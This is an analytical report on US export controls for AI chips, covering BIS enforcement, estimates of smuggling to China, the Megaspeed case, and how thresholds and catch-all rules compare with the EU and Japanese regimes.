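John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the data-centre control as "an important step" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Others were struck by who had drafted it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's name for AI, credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, so the officials who must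 interpret the rule did not choose its wording. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US research institute: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

Governments in South-East Asia responded cautiously. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore is reviewing the details with US authorities and wants to secure what its ministries call "trusted access" for local companies. The new licence requirement for the five countries exempts US-headquartered buyers if the supplier files reports, so Amazon or Microsoft can equip a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean rival can. *Clearer US chip rules sought* (The Star, 2026) reports calls in Malaysia for clearer guidance and more support for companies that now need licences.

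Those affected had no chance to comment before the rule took effect. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export control law to issue the 132-page rule without the usual notice. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, which leaves it 29 days to make changes before existing data centres must have licences.

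## Enforcement: what is checked, found and punished

Under the November 2026 rule, data-centre operators with large Chinese customers must apply for licences, and BIS has to find those that don't, just as it has to find violators of every other control on AI hardware. In 2024, BIS had fewer than 600 funded positions, while US companies sent nearly 1.8 million shipments to China and Hong Kong.

### Money, inspectors and visits

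*Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose only from 403 to 585. Those positions include licensing officers as well as enforcement staff. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested $239 million for defence-related work, including more enforcement at home and abroad, about twice the $117 million that Congress had enacted for 2024. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 mentions a "major ramp-up" in enforcement personnel in 2026 without giving a number.

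BIS finds out what became of an export mainly through end-use checks, in which a US official visits the foreign buyer. The bureau completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, only 54 of them before the goods shipped. Export control officers posted at US embassies and consulates did about 88 per cent of the checks. According to a House bill reproduced by Congress.wiki, there were 11 of these officers in 2025. If that was the number all year, each averaged about 147 checks, or nearly three a week, often in several countries. Other officials do the rest, and GAO warned in a review of firearms exports that some Commerce staff were doing checks without guidance from BIS.

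A check ends in one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is using the item as the licence and the regulations allow. "Unfavorable" means there are signs of misuse or diversion. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, for example because the buyer had disappeared or refused access. BIS staff should put buyers rated unfavorable or unverified on an internal watch list. They can also nominate an unverified buyer for the public Unverified List, which BIS uses to warn exporters that it could not confirm the company's legitimacy.

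The buyer often knows that an inspector is coming, because BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the visits under a 2004 understanding with the United States. Under a tougher policy that BIS adopted in October 2022, it can start adding a company to the Unverified List if a government prevents a check for 60 days, and can start moving the company to the Entity List after another 60 days.

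The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts the shipments to China and Hong Kong that BIS selected for a visit.

| Fiscal year | Exports | Selected for a visit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 1 in 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 1 in 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 1 in 32,600 |
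| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 1 in 10,300 |

The new policy came a week into fiscal year 2023, so the threat of listing may explain the jump. But China also lifted its pandemic restrictions that winter, which would have made visits easier anyway.

A low rate is not alarming in itself, because most exports are harmless, but the follow-up is harder to excuse. Of the 642 checks in the table, 99 were still open in BIS's system months or years later, and 23 of those had never taken place. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff had not put the Chinese parties on the watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The bureau accepted the recommendations but disputed the conclusion that its enforcement in China was inadequate, because besides visits it uses licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry and companies' own disclosures.

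### How BIS chooses what to visit

A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), describes how staff pick shipments. It concerns exports that might reach Russia and Belarus, but many of its findings are about BIS's general methods. Specialists search millions of shipping records by hand, using filters and spreadsheets, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". BIS gives them lists of priority customs codes and Export Control Classification Numbers, sometimes on paper. One specialist looked back 12 months and another up to five years, and most of those interviewed did not know or use the bureau's targeting guide.

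Before a visit, specialists try to get a product description, technical specifications or a photograph from the exporter, but these documents are not mandatory. In 111 of the 157 checks the auditors reviewed, staff had left shipping records or other evidence out of the central system.

According to the audit, 544 of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 were favourable, 94 were unverified and 38 were unfavourable. The unfavourable share, about 6 per cent, does not measure how often exporters' goods are diverted, because specialists try to check suspicious shipments, which raises the share, and buyers warned in advance can prepare, which lowers it.

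### How many AI chips get through

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington research institute, made an early estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied roughly a tenth of the computing power that China acquired that year for training AI models. The researchers used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases, so the estimate depends on their assumptions about how many cases went undetected.

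Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" were smuggled to China through the end of 2025, with 90 per cent confidence. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's total AI computing power. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so these figures cannot be compared directly with a count of chips. Indictments and investigative reporting alone account for nearly 300,000. If the low estimate is right, almost all smuggling has therefore come to light, but if the high estimate is right, less than a fifth has.

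Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), says it matters greatly whether 50 or 90 per cent of smuggling is hidden. Epoch's documented total would imply 600,000 smuggled H100-equivalents if 50 per cent is hidden, and three million, well beyond Epoch's own range, if 90 per cent is.

Trade statistics offer a check that does not start from known cases. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap only suggests smuggling, because customs records can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods in transit or different product codes. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a study for the research organisation C4ADS, uses Chinese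 government records, trade data and company filings to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through South-East Asia. The study supports the view that the trade continues, but tracing routes cannot give a total.

Officials also have no settled count of how many Nvidia chips may have gone to China. Senators questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, about the number on 3 December 2026. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) discusses what remains unanswered.

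### What Nvidia could see of Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and others, reportedly imported at least 136,000 of them, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) collects the press reports. Investigators want to know whether some of the chips themselves went to China, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

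A joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) gives the official dates. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

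Outsiders could see some warning signs at Megaspeed. When New York Times reporters visited its Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and heard that most of the directors were based in China. Under BIS's guidance, having so few people in the office would be a red flag for a company with billions of dollars of orders. But a cloud business needs many chips and few office staff, and renting to Chinese customers gave Megaspeed a lawful reason to order so many. These facts don't establish what Nvidia knew, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) notes that the Justice Department's statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia.

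In late 2025, at the government's request, Nvidia looked for the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had bought and at first could not find about 50,000 of them, more than a third. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all the chips, but it hasn't said how many were in those warehouses.

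Revell's *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List in late November 2026. That was 17 months after the visit. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the grounds, a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other companies were or would become involved in diversion. BIS made no finding that any diversion had happened. The listing covers all items subject to the EAR, so even a maker of unlisted optical boards now needs a licence to sell to Megaspeed.

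Why the Megaspeed inquiry took so long is in dispute. AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked the Commerce Department what influence Nvidia had over it. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) notes that most of the account comes from unnamed officials, and that the department says it acted "strictly by the book". Singapore's government says it received "limited information or assistance" after asking for help in September 2025. By 1 December 2026 prosecutors had announced no charges.

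In another large case, someone inside the seller allegedly knew about the diversion. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder and board member of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through intermediaries in South-East Asia. Grunewald notes that a Bangkok firm reportedly received servers worth at least about that much, which would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and that all of Thailand has a few hundred. Anyone who compared the order with that capacity would have had good reason to ask questions.

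### Why cases end in settlements

A criminal conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation, and a civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million for exports to a company on the Entity List. BIS called this the statutory maximum, which implies that the goods were worth about $126 million.

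BIS reports $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025, compared with about $16 million in 2024. A large part of the increase came from Cadence's settlement, which accounts for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. In fiscal year 2025, the bureau's investigations also led to 65 convictions, but many concerned guns, drugs or aircraft parts. Warning letters were much more common than fines. The bureau sent 455 letters and completed 53 administrative enforcement actions.

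Civil liability for listed chips is strict, so proof of knowledge matters most for unlisted ones. Investigators have to reconstruct what particular people believed on the day of export. The best evidence is usually internal messages, as in the Cadence case, but careful wrongdoers write few of them. If a foreign intermediary lied to the seller, the records and witnesses that would show the seller didn't believe the lie may be in a country that won't provide them. A distributor, a server maker and a reseller may also each have known only a small part of what happened.

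The inspector general found that a case generally takes four to five years to investigate and close, and that BIS had closed only seven of the 290 Russia and Belarus cases it opened during the audit period. The government generally has five years from a violation to start a civil penalty case, so a slow investigation can miss the deadline unless the company agrees to extend it, as companies hoping for leniency often do.

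Companies and BIS both have reasons to settle. A company avoids a trial and limits the risk of an export ban, which could cost it more than any fine. BIS gets its penalty without exposing intelligence sources or risking a ruling that narrows the definition of knowledge. As a result, courts rarely decide how much suspicion counts as knowledge, and other exporters have to guess from settlement papers that BIS and the company negotiated.

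### Finding hardware that inspectors don't recognise

None of these cases and estimates involves an optical, analog or spiking accelerator, so we can only infer how enforcement would work for them. The methods used to find diverted Nvidia chips would probably work much less well on these accelerators.

Hardware below the thresholds is hard to find in shipping records. Specialists filter the records by customs code and classification number, but an EAR99 board has no control-list number to search for. A board classified under 3A991 or 4A994 shares that number with huge quantities of ordinary computing hardware. The customs description might be just "computer parts". Forty boards at an assumed $10,000 each would be worth $400,000, one eight-thousandth of the gap in the Malaysian trade data, so analyzing such gaps would never reveal them.

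Investigators and journalists also find smuggled Nvidia chips because people advertise, resell and request them by name. The A100 appears in Chinese military tenders because it is well known. A new analog chip may have no resale market and no familiar part number. Scientists tend to describe unusual hardware in their papers, and reporters found American chips at China's nuclear weapons academy this way. But a paper usually appears long after the purchase.

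An inspector who does reach the laboratory can check a server full of H200s by comparing its serial numbers with the invoice. If the item is a prototype optical board, the inspector might not know which component does the computing or whether it is the same one that left the factory. Judging the board's use is harder still. Inspectors in 1998 could not tell what a supercomputer was calculating either, but they knew what a supercomputer was for. An optical board could process medical images or radar signals and would look the same doing either.

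An absence of known cases would prove little. If each diverted shipment had a 5 per cent chance of coming to light, the chance that 20 such shipments would all stay hidden is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The 5 per cent figure is only an assumption, but it shows why a lack of known cases isn't reliable evidence of compliance. The models from CNAS and Epoch AI don't help, because they need some known cases to extrapolate from.

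The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require checks on AI chips' locations. CSET's researchers favour timing how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than this method in any of them. But the chip has to authenticate itself when it responds. A simple analog accelerator might have no secure way to do this, and the ordinary processor paired with it could respond from anywhere.

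Novel accelerators have few makers and few buyers. Feldgoise points out that an AI chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. He adds that factories outside the United States make the AI chips sold abroad, which makes diversion harder for US officials to detect. By contrast, a start-up that ships boards from its own laboratory in California deals with the customer directly, and its exports appear in US records. In a few weeks, BIS could probably telephone every American company that sells optical or analog accelerators.

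These boards are also hard to use without help. Customers often need the maker's compiler to run a model on them, and analog memory cells can drift and need recalibration. Thousands of engineers already know how to program a smuggled H200, but the buyer of a diverted optical board may have to ask its maker for support. That request could reveal the diversion if it came from an unexpected address or concerned a workload that a hospital would never run.

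Less is also at stake with each board. Forty boards like Lightmatter's would have a combined TPP of about 42,000, less than that of three H200s. An eight-chip Nvidia server has the TPP of about 120 such boards, so if AI computing is the only concern, an inspector with time to pursue only one case should look for a missing server. That ranking could be wrong for a specialised military task that the optical board does unusually well, which its TPP would not show.

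Enforcement therefore depends heavily on the maker's own engineers, who are likely to notice a diversion before any official does. Because its earlier shipment remains lawful, the maker can report the diversion without admitting a violation. But it would then have to stop supporting the boards, and a start-up with six customers may be reluctant to lose one.

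## Clear thresholds or broad discretion

A performance threshold is much easier for a start-up that sells accelerators to follow than a rule that depends on what it knows about its customers. The start-up can measure its own chip, compare the result with the thresholds in 3A090 and get the same answer for every buyer in a given country. A competitor with the same chip faces the same restriction. If a case reaches court, the government can prove the chip's performance from a datasheet, without having to establish what a salesperson believed.

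Defenders of catch-all rules reply that officials have to set a performance threshold in advance, when nobody knows which property of a chip will matter in five years. BIS stopped counting lower-precision operations in 2006 and had to count them again in 2022, while the rule against knowingly supplying a nuclear weapons laboratory did not have to change during that time.

### The A800 and H800

As first issued in October 2022, 3A090 covered a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so BIS had in effect set the thresholds to fit a known product.

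Nvidia made chips it could legally sell to China by reducing only the link speed. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but had a link speed of 400 GB/s. The H800, which DeepSeek used for V3, followed in 2023 with a link speed of 400 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link test, so a TPP of 4800 was enough by itself to require a licence, and both chips needed one. The new thresholds took effect on 17 November 2023, about a year after the A800 appeared. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below them, and BIS eventually stopped that chip with a letter.

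This is the best evidence against thresholds, though it is easy to overstate. Nvidia obeyed the published rule, and its Chinese customers got worse chips than they would otherwise have bought. BIS overestimated how much slow links between chips would hurt, since engineers can organise training so that chips exchange less data. A knowledge-based catch-all would not obviously have done better, because many of the buyers were commercial AI companies and training a commercial model was not a forbidden use. Only a better threshold or a letter from BIS would have stopped those sales.

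Makers of novel accelerators mostly don't need to design their chips to stay just under a threshold, because the chips fall below it anyway. For these chips, the relevant weakness of thresholds is how long BIS takes to correct them. BIS took a year to deal with one of the most closely watched chips in the world, and it would probably take longer to notice an optical chip with few customers.

Publishing a threshold also warns buyers. When companies asked for more time to prepare for the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers.

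### Careful firms and careless ones

The usual complaint about catch-all rules is that they create uncertainty. In comments on the October 2022 package, one party warned the Bureau of Industry and Security that smaller firms would "over-comply" by refusing legitimate sales. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's complaint that customers were dropping basic US products that no specific control covered, and that foreign suppliers, some of them Chinese, would replace the US suppliers.

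BIS disagreed that only a handful of experts could understand the rule, but it simplified 3A090. It also replaced a general clause that covered anything on the control list that met the chip thresholds with named paragraphs in nine entries.

The package contained thresholds as well as end-use rules, so the catch-alls were not solely to blame. A threshold with enough conditions attached can be as hard to apply as a test of knowledge. But knowledge tests also burden careful sellers most, though they need the tests least. A seller that asks about the end use and gets a vague answer drops the customer, while one that doesn't ask may have no knowledge, and so no duty to apply for a licence, unless it is deliberately avoiding the facts.

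### When each kind of rule is cheaper

Legal scholars distinguish rules, which settle in advance what the law requires, from standards, which leave an official or court to decide afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive safely is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for those who judge them later. People are also more likely to comply if they can easily find out what the law requires.

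The number of times people will use the law therefore matters a great deal. Counting only the cost of writing and applying it, a rule is cheaper if

n > (R − S) ÷ (s − r)

where n is the number of transactions before the law needs rewriting, R and S are the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and r and s are the costs of applying each to one transaction.

Suppose, for illustration, that a threshold costs $2 million more to develop than a catch-all, and that a seller spends $500 per order applying the threshold or $4,500 per order investigating the buyer under the catch-all. The threshold pays for itself after 500 orders, which sellers of mainstream AI chips would reach quickly. But if all the makers of one kind of optical accelerator together fill 30 orders a year, and design changes make the metric obsolete after two years, the threshold would cover only 60 orders and the catch-all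 would be far cheaper.

A standard therefore suits rare, fast-changing hardware better, especially if the chip is analog and hard to score, because applying a threshold to it is not easy either. But a start-up has no compliance department, and an extra $4,500 on an order for a few boards may be enough to make it give up on exports.

Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be. Export controls mix rules and standards. The nuclear catch-all specifies the forbidden use in advance, as a rule does, and leaves open only how much a seller must suspect before the control applies. An "is informed" letter works as a rule for a single recipient. It takes little work to write because it only has to describe one product or buyer, and the recipient can apply it without guessing.

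### An illustrative count of errors

Costs of writing and applying the law leave out mistakes. Consider an invented case in which sellers make 1,000 shipments of unlisted accelerators, of which 10 go to a barred use. A knowledge test leads sellers to stop 30 per cent of those 10 and to halt 5 per cent of the other 990:

10 × 0.30 = 3 barred shipments stopped

990 × 0.05 = 49.5, or about 50, innocent shipments delayed

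Seven barred shipments still get through, and only about one in 18 of the halted shipments was really a problem.

| Control | Barred shipments stopped | Innocent shipments delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold that none of the chips reach | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge test | 3 | about 50 |
| Licence for every shipment | at most 10 | 990 |

The knowledge test is worth having if stopping one barred shipment justifies delaying about 17 innocent ones, as it surely does when the shipment is bound for a nuclear weapons laboratory. Requiring a licence for every shipment instead would stop at most seven more barred shipments and delay about 940 more innocent ones, or at least 134 for each one stopped. Officials would miss some of the seven, because they would often be reading the same false statements the seller was given.

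The result depends heavily on the assumed 30 per cent. If careless sellers make most of the barred shipments, the test might stop only one of the 10, while careful sellers would still halt 50 innocent orders. No one has measured either rate for novel accelerators.

### Vagueness and secrecy in court

US courts have rarely accepted an exporter's argument that the law was too vague, but they have been stricter about what prosecutors must prove. Most of the leading cases arose under arms-export law, which the State Department administers through its own Munitions List, so they are only a partial guide to the EAR.

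The defendants in *United States v. Wu* (2013) were two traders who had shipped phase shifters, small chips that adjust the timing of radio waves, to China without a licence. The Munitions List covered parts "specifically designed or modified" for certain military electronics, except those in normal commercial use. Chief Judge Lynch rejected the claim that this wording was too vague to apply to them. They ran a multimillion-dollar business that sought military customers, suppliers had warned them in writing, and they could have asked for an official ruling. The law also punished only wilful violations, which protected people who made honest mistakes.

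The court nevertheless threw out the two convictions for the phase shifters. The State Department first ruled on one of the chips 18 months after the shipments and never formally ruled on the other. Commerce had earlier treated both as dual-use goods, while a Defense Department committee had privately told the maker that they belonged under the arms rules. The trial judge had told the jury to accept the State Department's view, but the jury should have decided for itself whether the list covered the chips when they left the country.

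The same defendants had also exported signal converters that were on the Commerce Control List, and their convictions under the EAR for those exports stood. The trial judge had made a similar mistake on these counts, but it was harmless because the entry covered converters rated from −55 to 125 degrees Celsius, and anyone could compare that range with the manufacturer's ordering information. The case shows how much a measurable threshold can help a prosecutor.

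Thresholds are not always clearer. The court said that a law is vague if it is uncertain which fact the government must prove, but not if that fact is merely hard to prove. The nuclear catch-all is clear in this sense, because the government must show that the seller knew of a nuclear use. For an analog chip, the threshold may be vaguer than the catch-all, since nobody has settled what the chip's bit length is.

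Courts have also considered vagueness under the dual-use rules. In *United States v. Lachman* (2004), Judge Dyk interpreted "specially designed". The defendants had exported a control panel with an industrial press too small to need a licence, but the panel could also run a larger, controlled press. According to Export Law Blog, the court chose the broader and vaguer of two definitions and ruled against the exporters.

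Secrecy troubled the judges more in *United States v. Pulungan* (2009). Doli Pulungan had tried to send 100 riflescopes to Indonesia, and the Munitions List covered scopes "manufactured to military specifications". A State Department official testified that this model qualified but would not say what the specifications were or why the scope met them. Chief Judge Easterbrook compared keeping a designation "in a desk drawer" until a criminal trial to the methods of totalitarian regimes. The court reversed the conviction because the government had not shown that Pulungan knew the scopes needed a licence. He had thought he was breaking an embargo, but it had ended two years earlier.

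This objection mostly doesn't apply to an "is informed" letter, since the company it binds has read it. The objection would apply if the government used a letter to one chipmaker to punish another that had never seen it.

### The European and Japanese catch-alls

Article 4 of the European Union (2021) regulation on dual-use goods gives the exporter a smaller role than the EAR do. If the authorities tell an exporter that unlisted goods "are or may be intended" for a listed use, the exporter needs an authorisation. An exporter who is aware of such a use without having been told must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require an authorisation. The regulation does not define "aware". Member states may also require an authorisation when the exporter has grounds to suspect such a use.

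The listed uses are weapons of mass destruction and missiles that can carry them, military end uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military goods. For computing hardware, the military category is narrow. It covers goods built into weapons or other listed military items, equipment for developing, making or maintaining such items, and unfinished products for use in an arms factory. An optical board inside a military radar would count, but one that an army uses to sort intelligence reports probably would not. Whether China is under an embargo in the regulation's sense is also debatable, because the regulation requires a formal decision and European leaders adopted the 1989 embargo as a political declaration.

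Japan moved towards the American approach when it revised its export controls in 2025. Japanese machine tools and electronic components had turned up in the production of conventional weapons since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025), a presentation by the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025) explains that the revision introduced "know" conditions for conventional arms, so exporters must check the use and the user themselves. For exports to 27 trusted countries, called Group A, an exporter needs a licence only if METI sends a notice. The notices are meant to catch goods routed through those countries to other destinations.

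The new duty took effect on 9 October 2025 and covers only certain unlisted goods, including integrated circuits, machine tools and navigation equipment. Baker McKenzie's *輸出管理規制及び対ロシア制裁等のアップデート* (2025) says that exporters judge the risk themselves, and that the government tried to make the conditions clear enough to limit the burden. METI's presentation also warns exporters not to rely on others. In one of its examples, a company accepted a manufacturer's incorrect certificate that goods were uncontrolled, and METI treated the resulting export as a violation.

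The table compares how the three systems treat a sale of forty unlisted optical boards to an unlisted buyer in China. In this example, the seller knows how the boards will be used and has received no notice, and the boards are EAR99 under the American system.

| Use | United States | European Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing nuclear weapons | Licence | Notify; authorities decide | Licence |
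| Part of a military radar | Generally no licence | Notify, if China counts as embargoed | Licence, if the boards count as integrated circuits |
| Training a commercial AI model | Generally no licence | No duty under Article 4 | No duty under the catch-all |

The European procedure suits small companies best, because they have to report what they know but do not have to work out the legal consequences. The authorities must have enough staff to answer, and the company presumably has to hold the shipment while it waits.

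### Designs between the two

Under a rebuttable presumption, the seller starts from a set assumption but can prove it wrong. Japan's End User List works roughly this way. It names 835 organisations in 15 countries and regions, according to METI's *Review of the End User List Providing Information on Foreign Entities* (2025). Exporters need a licence to sell to these organisations unless it is evident that the goods will not be used for weapons development, but the list is not an embargo.

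Such a presumption is useful only to the extent that exporters can get the evidence to rebut it. BIS chose a transistor count as its test because a foundry can do the counting. A company selling an optical board to a university on the Japanese list can show that a teaching laboratory ordered it, but can hardly show that nobody will ever move it to another laboratory. The "evident" standard is therefore likely to require a licence application in most cases, except for goods with no plausible military use.

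Official classification rulings address the other uncertainty, which is about the chip itself. BIS already classifies products on request, and the judges in *Wu* rejected the vagueness claim partly because exporters could ask the State Department. Few companies make novel accelerators, so BIS could probably rule on most of their products for less than it would cost to design a new metric. But a ruling may help only the company that asked for it. The riflescope's manufacturer had known the State Department's view since 2003, but the public still didn't know it when Pulungan tried to buy the scopes four years later.

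BIS could publish its rulings, with trade secrets removed, so that each one served as a small rule for later sellers. The European Union does something similar for surveillance technology. If all member states agree that essentially identical transactions need an authorisation, the Commission publishes the type of goods and, where appropriate, the destinations. Easterbrook suggested keeping the regulation's general description and adding the models that officials have already tested, introduced by "including but not limited to". Such a list would give makers of analog and optical chips some firm examples without exempting later designs. Buyers would also learn which products to avoid, although with so few suppliers they may not have many alternatives.

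A safe harbour would protect sellers who had carried out specified checks. BIS proposed one in 2004 but never adopted it. In the invented case of 1,000 shipments, suppose a safe harbour cut the number of innocent shipments that sellers halt from about 50 to 25, but let one of the three barred shipments through. This would be worthwhile only if letting that shipment through did less harm than delaying 25 innocent ones. A safe harbour therefore makes more sense for sales to ordinary commercial buyers than for sales where nuclear weapons are a serious possibility.

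The main risk of a safe harbour is that smugglers learn how to satisfy its checklist. Asking for a company registration and a signed statement of end use would have done little to stop a working company like Sophgo. A maker of optical boards could meet conditions that are harder to fake, such as having its own engineers install the boards and capping yearly sales to each customer. The protection would also have to end as soon as the maker learned of a barred use, or the safe harbour would reward the maker for ignoring it.

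Sellers could also notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before shipping. In 2023 BIS created a licence exception that requires this, Notified Advanced Computing, for some less powerful listed chips. With a similar duty for large orders of unlisted accelerators, BIS could send an "is informed" letter before the goods left, and the seller would not have to decide whether its suspicions amounted to knowledge. BIS would have to define "accelerator" for this purpose, but the definition could be loose, because including a harmless chip would mean only a form and a short wait.
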